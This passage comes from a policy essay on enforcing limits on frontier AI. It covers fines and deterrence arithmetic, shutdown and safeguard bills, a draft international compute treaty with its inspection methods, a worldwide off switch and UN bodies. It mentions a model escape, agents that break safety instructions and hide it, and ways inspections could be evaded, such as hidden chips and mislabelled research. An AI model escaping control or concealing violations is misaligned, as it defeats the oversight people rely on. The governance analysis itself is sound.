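| SB 53 (in force) | Failing to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the company's own safety framework; false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | 50,000 violations |
| Unfair Competition Law (in force) | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation by each defendant | 20 million violations by one defendant |
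| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Defying a shutdown order | Up to $20 million a day | 2,500 days, or almost seven years |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned bill) | Disabling safeguards; knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Criminal penalties | Does not apply |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison | Does not apply |

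MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* reports that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million and that only the attorney general can sue. If a violation has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains of up to $100,000. The legislature had cut the cap from $10 million, but the higher cap would have made little difference in this example.

Most of SB 53's duties concern documents, and a million-dollar fine may be reasonable for a late report. The law also punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set safety standards and enforce them. Mowshowitz lists separate penalty sections in AB 1 and SB 27, which legislators can still amend.

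In the suit against OpenAI, the total civil penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for every user reached by a misleading promise, 10 million users would bring the total to $50 billion. The state also wants restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

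The federal bill's fine of $20 million a day suits its offence better. A company could hardly hide that it was defying a shutdown order, so the probability of detection would be close to 1. The fine would exceed a model's daily revenue unless the model earned at least $7.3 billion a year.

Fines have a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer is worth $30 billion, a $50 billion fine deters it no more than a $30 billion one. Executives who believe that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world economy may also value the gain at far more than $5 billion, and no fine would deter them.

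Better detection is therefore worth more than a larger fine. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the necessary penalty falls to $10 billion. Repeated checks can together reach that chance even if each one is weak. If the forbidden work went on for a year and each monthly check had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of detection over the year would be 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72 per cent, and a penalty of about $7 billion would be enough. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a label that fooled one evaluator would probably fool the next.

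The condition leaves out some consequences that would help deter a company, such as losing customers and staff. It also leaves out appeals and settlements, which reduce what companies finally pay.

### Prison, licences and court orders

The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company could pay any fine, because the executive would serve the sentence personally. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would allow sentences of up to 20 years, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company was building superintelligence and that a particular person was responsible. Most juries would find this hard to judge before the system existed. Such long sentences might also frighten employees into destroying records instead of reporting a mistake.

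Khanna's bill would punish employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. These acts are easier to prove because a computer can record who changed a setting. But engineers sometimes have to switch off a log to repair it. According to Stan's account, the bill applies the word "knowingly" only to the separate crime of deploying an unauthorised system. Congress should require proof of intent for both crimes.

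The engineer in the example might not have committed either crime, because labelling research as a safety test does not disable anything and the developer has not deployed the successor. The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI that destroys civilian populations, but the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter anyone reckless enough to risk that outcome.

Civil suits can also put pressure on individuals. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a case over ChatGPT against both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida alleges deceptive practices and harm to the public, including children, but not illegal research. Still, a chief executive who might have to pay personally has a reason to ask what the safety team has found.

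Under a licensing system like Khanna's, the agency could suspend a developer's permission to train new models. This would cost the company future income even if it had no cash to pay a fine. If the suspension covered only research, customers such as hospitals and banks could keep using existing models.

Such a suspension can meet the same deterrence condition through lost time instead of a fine. The developer gained a head start of about 75 days. If a day of delay harms the developer as much as a day's lead helps it, a halt of more than 75 / 0.1 = 750 days would outweigh the gain at a 10 per cent chance of detection. A halt of about two years is severe, but a regulator could impose it, unlike a fine larger than the company's value.

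A court could also order the developer not to use the successor, which would take away its gain. The condition then becomes p × (F + G) > G, so the fine has to exceed G × (1 − p) / p = $45 billion. Taking away the gain is not enough by itself, because the developer would still keep it nine times out of ten.

Closing the company would be the harshest remedy, but the weights and the staff's knowledge would survive, and whoever bought the company's assets could continue the research. The court would also have to keep control of the weights.

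Court orders are most useful against a company that intends to continue a violation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Once a judge issues such an order, officials only have to show that the company disobeyed it, not that the practice is unfair or dangerous, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. But the order comes after the first offence, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

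### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September that calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though "morally binding".

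The commitments had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies now have until 31 December to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

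The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Such controls would address escapes like the one in July but would not limit automated research, so an auditor who checked only these controls would have no reason to question the false label in the example.

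Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could embarrass a company, but it couldn't impose fines without a law authorizing them.

The accord has two advantages over the bills. Its auditors should be in place before any of the bills can pass, and they could gain experience needed for later laws. The companies have also made their promises in public, so a state could sue one of them for deception if it advertised an independent audit that never took place, much as California has sued OpenAI.

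### If Congress overrides the states

Nearly all the enforceable rules described here are California's, and Congress could suspend many of them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a federal framework for AI. For three years after taking effect, it would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, could take it up.

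If the draft became law in June 2027, the override would last until June 2030. SB 27's cap could then apply for only about two months, and its independent checks, due to begin in October 2028, would not start on time. The override would probably also block AB 1's assessments and evaluators, along with much of SB 53. General laws on deception and public nuisance would probably remain in force because they cover every business, so Bonta's suit could continue.

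A single national law would have several advantages. Federal inspectors could follow a developer that moved its research from California to Texas, and a company would not have to label the same job differently for several states. Federal officials also control chip exports and can draw on the intelligence agencies. But the benefit depends on what the framework requires. If it provided only for voluntary audits, Congress would have removed the existing weak penalties without adding new ones.

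In November 2025, Bonta joined 36 attorneys general from both parties in opposing an earlier attempt to override state AI laws through a defence bill. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) says they wanted states to be free to use existing laws and develop new ones. The Great American AI Act would largely preserve states' use of existing laws but block new ones. Congress could avoid a gap in enforcement by delaying the override until federal inspectors have started work.

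### Moving the research abroad

A developer could also move its research to a country with no such limits. American evaluators would then need that country's permission to enter the building, and its courts might refuse to help enforce a subpoena. If the move cut the chance of detection from 10 to 2 per cent, the penalty needed to deter a $5 billion gain would rise from $50 billion to $250 billion. Executives who also moved might avoid prison, because countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries.

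American law could still apply to a company that moved abroad but kept selling its models in the United States. Congress could impose a limit on every developer with American customers, wherever it did its research, and courts could seize the company's American assets to pay a fine. If the company moved only its data centre, the engineers directing the work from San Francisco could still give evidence or face charges.

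The move would be hard to hide because shipping tens of thousands of advanced chips would leave records. The government could also block their export. But a company that already owned enough chips abroad, and was willing to give up its American customers, would escape most of these measures. The system it built could still reach American computers over the internet, and American officials would need the host government's help to inspect or stop it.

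## International agreements and how they would be checked

If only one country sets a limit, the work may continue elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A longer pause would have to bind nearly every country with enough chips to continue the work.

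Such an agreement needs a limit shared by all members, a way to check that they keep to it, a response to cheating, and terms for ending the agreement. Few governments would sign without those terms, because none knows what it will think of AI in ten years.

### Company calls and first talks

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, but conceded that nobody could yet verify this. It wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. A credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic promised to help build verification systems.

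Four days later OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, with the ability to slow frontier development when necessary (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). In the same post, they list an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals and expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, but they give no date for slowing development.

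In July Altman proposed a forum, led by the United States, that would make AI available to countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Access is an incentive to join, but China is unlikely to accept American leadership in return for technology it can mostly build itself. OpenAI also says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

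Some sceptics saw Anthropic's call as marketing. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology as saying that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". That may well be true, but a working method of verification would be just as useful even if its sponsors had mixed motives.

Governments have done less. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name suggests more than the two governments agreed to. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports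 that they also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could be important if an escaped model spread from one country to the other.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work. No agreement between the two countries so far limits what AI systems either may train.

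### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a halt that could last decades. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a simpler draft treaty, which centered on a global cap on training compute and left an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues keep the cap and add rules on where chips may be, what people may research and when countries may use force.

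| Activity | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training above 10^22 operations but below these bans | Needs approval beforehand, approved methods and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored data centre |

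By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit for new models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to disclose all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either government could block the other's projects. The coalition could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

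The limit of 16 chips is meant to fit these thresholds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists would spend. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small group with a legal cluster would find it impractical to break the ban.

This calculation would no longer hold if training needed less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. At the lower rate, it would take ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years before 10^22 operations could achieve what 10^24 achieve now. At the higher rate, it would take just over 13 months. From then on, anyone with a legal cluster could train a model with the banned ability in a week, without telling anybody.

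The draft's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would have to agree for the change to last longer. The draft would also restrict research that makes training cheaper. Lowering the thresholds alone would eventually fail, because inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

### What inspectors could see

Countries would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into declared data centres and hand over a register of the chips. Private owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them and use them remotely. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

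| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Records of chip production and sales | How many chips a country should have | Smuggled chips and old stock without records |
| Inspectors, cameras, and power and heat sensors | Whether declared chips are there and how hard they are working | Chips at undeclared sites |
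| Limits on data traffic between chips | Nothing directly, but they make large training runs impractical | New training methods that need less traffic |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether the operator described a job honestly | Jobs on chips that nobody declared |
| Monitoring devices built into chips | Where a chip is, and perhaps whether it is training a model | Older chips, and owners who defeat the device |
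| Interviews and informants | Secret projects and the intentions behind them | Small teams whose members stay silent |

The built-in devices would be the least intrusive way to check compliance, but versions that could withstand a determined government may be two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off.

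The most obvious way to cheat is to hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. If 16 chips would take two years to reach the training limit, 1,000 hidden chips would take about 12 days (730 × 16 / 1,000). A training run a hundred times that size would take them more than three years. A government could therefore break the limit at a hidden site with 1,000 chips before anyone noticed, but it could not go far beyond the limit unless training came to need much less computation.

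Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would receive at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the coalition's executive council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and each government would still have its spies and satellites, but this is a serious gap in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other.

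### Why research is harder to check

A forbidden training run needs thousands of chips, electricity and a building. A forbidden idea may need three people and some ordinary computers.

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps developers spread training over many small clusters, or improves AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Inspectors would also look for indirect evidence. For example, if a developer submitted a permitted training run that used an unknown method, that would probably mean somebody had been doing forbidden research.

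The authors consider this manageable because so few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a government that wanted a secret programme could recruit from among them.

Automated research makes the method much weaker, because interviewing researchers does not help when they are copies of a model. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that restrictions aimed at people would then be far less effective.

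In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could assume that existing models were too weak to advance AI much merely by being used, so their draft agreement limits training but lets those models run. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. A ban on large training runs would not stop a developer from using such a model to develop better training methods, on the same chips that serve its customers.

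An agreement signed now would have to require monitoring of what existing models do as well as what developers train. This is much more intrusive than monitoring training alone, and it involves many more machines. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few.

### Responding to cheating

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

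The draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort, including against countries that had never joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country taking such action would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

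Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They also point out that states already do this without such a clause, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked might break its promise not to retaliate. The evidence used to justify an attack might also be wrong. The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

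The threat is therefore credible against a small country but much less credible against the two countries that matter most. Barnett replies that leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own companies would also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible when they sign, but their successors ten years later may see the danger differently.

### How an agreement would end

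Most proposals focus on the restrictions and contain little about how to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved. The agreements mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke compared possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by their accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if it is met only when AI has become safer to develop, and verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met.

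| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to each country | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

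Nobody yet knows how to write down the most accurate condition. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the members could not accept them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long, so the other members would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

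The plan favours whoever wants to resume first. A government that wanted to end the limit could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The cap would also weaken in the meantime. If training efficiency tripled every year and nobody restricted research, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve as much as a run with 243 (3^5) times the compute at the start. Finke acknowledges that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development.

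At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and they suggest lifting its restrictions only after safety researchers have built up a record of success over several years. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. It could still face protective actions afterwards. They also mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

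These terms would make it hard for a country to sign the treaty, build up an industry under its protection and then withdraw, but it would also be hard to persuade any government to sign. Finke's version is more likely to come into force, and could at least serve as a first agreement while governments found out whether verification worked.

### A worldwide off switch

Governments could also prepare for a halt without agreeing to one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this preparation an "off switch" for AI. It would let an authority stop all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary, whereas a company's off switch stops one model.

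The technical part is the ability to find and shut down dangerous systems and projects quickly, and then stop anyone from starting new ones. It would rely largely on tracking and monitoring chips. The legal part is the power to order a halt. Barnett and Scher ask, for example, whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what law. The institutional part is an organisation with a clear chain of command that knows when to act, since a false alarm would be expensive.

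The proposal leaves open who would give the order, but names the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as possibilities. The US government could probably act fastest, but only on its own territory. A coalition could act across more territory, provided its members had agreed beforehand on what would count as an emergency.

A halt could have three stages. Officials would first deal with the immediate danger, such as a model that had escaped and was trying to gain power. Next would come a pause of months or years while governments worked out something more durable. A moratorium of years or longer would follow. Halts could also vary in scope, and officials might stop the largest training runs but leave ordinary use alone. The first version of a system for imposing halts could cover only one country.

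Barnett and Scher think people who see no need for a halt should still want the option. Critics can answer that governments tend to find uses for the powers they have. Barnett and Scher reply that an off switch controlled by many countries is less open to abuse than a world in which one country wins the AI race and dictates to the rest. That may be so, but this compares the switch with one of the worst alternatives, and it does not rule out a government misusing the switch merely because it dislikes a foreign competitor.

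### How governments could lose the option

An off switch for AI is only possible while governments can still reach the things it would shut down. In August 2026 Barnett listed 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judged how far each could be reversed.

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Cheaper training methods; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; models that spread by themselves |
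| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips; training spread over many small sites; an economy that depends on AI |
| Reversible | Lobbying by AI companies; governments that refuse inspections; owners who defeat the monitoring |

Political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse than technical ones. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, but nobody can withdraw a better training method once it is widely known.

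A dangerous model is hard to eliminate because its weights are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could delete a model in front of foreign inspectors and still be unable to prove that it had kept no other copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that could automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, so on his account an agreement has to be in place before such a model exists.

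He recommends some cheaper steps for now. Governments could track chips, keep chip-making in a few countries, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They could also fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information, such as the locations of large data centres, with rivals.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. Uncertainty alone is a weak argument, because it would justify acting early against almost anything. A better argument is that most of these steps have few drawbacks and would also be useful for milder laws. The exception is renting instead of owning, which would make thousands of companies depend on a few cloud providers.

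### Burdens, power and trust

An equal limit would burden countries differently. The United States would give up its lead over China, which Finke puts at around seven months. China would give up the chance to overtake, and other countries would lose the chance to build frontier models at all. Scher and colleagues reply that members would get security, chips and access to AI services, while outsiders would be refused chips. The same caps would also apply to the strongest countries, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of them keep nuclear weapons. However, members would not have equal power to change the rules, because the council could amend the treaty without asking the others.

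People who worry about concentrated power also object that a system for tracking chips, training runs and researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence that obeyed them. They suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is a good one if superintelligence is close, but less convincing if it is decades away, because the surveillance would start long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

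The most common objection to such agreements is that the United States and China distrust each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related question of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise made today may mean little once one side is far stronger, because the penalties for breaking it will then look small. Leaders and their intentions also change. Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. When Google DeepMind's program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

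Patell and Guest find that it is easier to reassure a rival that is unsure whether overwhelming superiority is possible, or whether the United States would want to abuse it. They also favour measures that make an attack difficult over mere declarations. Inspectors can check a country's data centres but not its intentions, so by that standard a limit on large training runs is a fairly promising subject for an agreement between two countries that distrust each other.

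### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspections are the best evidence that countries can verify an agreement without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty.

Frontier AI training, like a weapons programme, has also depended on large sites and scarce equipment from a few suppliers. Arms control negotiators have often agreed on numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974. They have also left out what they could not check. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. The same reasoning would favour an AI agreement that starts with large training runs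 and adds research later, although it could not leave research out for long because training is getting cheaper.

The differences between AI and nuclear weapons are just as important. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year, unlike the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Warheads are also easier for inspectors to count than copies of a model, and a stolen or hidden copy works as well as the original. The chips that train frontier models can also run a hospital's software, whereas enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Private companies own most of those chips, and the Cold War treaties hardly had to deal with private companies.

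Anthropic cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that verification can work, but adds that such systems took decades to build, and "we don't have that long." The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. The United States had already left the treaty on missile defence in 2002, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons has now expired.

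The value of an imperfect agreement depends on how much harm a single failure would do. About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. People generally still count the treaty as a success, because the world has survived a few extra nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues believe the world would not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so their draft agreement is severe. For someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further off, an agreement that only slowed most developers for a few years could still be worth having, and it would be much easier to negotiate.

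## What the United Nations could contribute

No United Nations body can order a laboratory to stop automating its research or to switch off a model. The Security Council could require governments to impose such orders, but any of its five permanent members can veto that decision, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers. The UN is more useful for preparatory work such as collecting evidence and drafting rules, because no country has a veto over most of it.

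| Function | UN body | Legal power | What it has done on AI | Where it would stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing facts | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Can assess evidence but not demand it | A first report, and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in | Companies hold most of the evidence |
| Discussion | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Can meet, but cannot bind anyone | A first meeting in July 2026 | Major powers can ignore it |
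| Stating norms | General Assembly | Can recommend by majority vote | Resolutions without binding limits | Members can disregard a recommendation |
| Negotiating a treaty | A conference called by the General Assembly, or an existing treaty forum | Binds only the countries that join | Nothing on self-improvement or shutdown | Countries with frontier developers can stay out |
| Inspection or coercion | A new agency, or the Security Council | An agency has the powers its members grant; the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force | A first Council meeting on frontier AI risk | Refusal to join, or a veto |

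### Evidence from the scientific panel

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's central warning in its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together over the summer in a real system rather than a laboratory exercise.

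The panel's 40 experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Lawmakers could borrow that definition for a shutdown duty, since it covers a model that people can still direct but no longer stop. They would have to define "reliably", for instance by requiring a company to pass a set number of shutdown drills.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. According to its summary, it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments. Leaving out recommendations and a likelihood estimate probably makes it easier for scientists from rival countries to agree on a text. But the paper will be of little help to a government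 that has to choose between a compute cap and a moratorium.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the models rather than as OpenAI's failure to supervise them. They think this draws attention away from corporate liability, a remedy that already works. They also criticise the panel for choosing this incident for its first brief and for its lack of openness.

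The criticism is partly fair, although the panel did say the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. A company can be careless with a model that also has a dangerous tendency. Liability may be enough to stop companies from being careless, but it would be less effective if, as the panel fears, current training methods produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did, because a company cannot stop that simply by deciding to.

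A bigger weakness is that the panel cannot demand documents. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, and published research. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI's public disclosures left out most of the cases in which it lost control of its AI.

The experts note that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Governments could fix this by passing their confidential incident reports to the panel. If each of ten developers had the same kind of failure once every two years, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but a shared register would receive five reports a year.

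### A discussion once a year

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss AI safety, the needs of developing countries and how national rules fit together. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces it to a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that the resolution that set up the Dialogue is not binding. The Dialogue's discussions are not binding either. The day before the Dialogue's launch in 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral governance of AI.

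The dialogue also meets too rarely to guide a limit that needs adjusting every quarter. The first meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, as METR has measured since 2024, it will grow about tenfold between the two meetings (2^(10/3) ≈ 10). The dialogue can still let countries without AI laboratories be heard.

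### Red lines from scientists and the General Assembly

Scientists proposed an international limit on self-improvement before any legislature did. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on a list of "red lines", things that no AI should do. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the group's conclusion that "decisive action is required to avoid catastrophic global outcomes from AI."

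One of the red lines was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists counted building a new AI of similar or greater ability as improvement. The rule therefore covers both AI research that runs without human involvement and a model that becomes hard to stop by copying itself.

The words "be able to" make the rule strict, because a model with the forbidden ability would break it even if nobody used that ability. Under the words "approval and assistance", a person must do more than sign off, but a company could still involve an engineer only nominally. Anthropic's current use of Claude would probably comply, since people still direct the work.

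In September 2025 a wider group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its organisers left the choice of red lines to governments, but their examples included self-replicating AI and AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. The organisers asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss.

The General Assembly could adopt the Beijing wording as a resolution. If members treated it as a question of peace and security, it would need two-thirds of the votes, or 129 if all 193 members voted. No country could veto the resolution, but it would not be legally binding. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a similarly non-binding resolution on safe and trustworthy AI proposed by the United States, but it set no limit on self-improvement.

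A resolution could still be useful if legislators copied its wording, because developers would then face the same definition in many countries. It would have much less influence if the United States voted against it.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has gone further than the Assembly. In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, he called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later, he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, 2026, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*).

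Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and to keep the limits until research has made it safe. Brakel (2026) repeated that request on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. Türk can investigate and embarrass companies and governments, but he cannot give them orders.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its signatories came from countries including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first signatories.

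They asked for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

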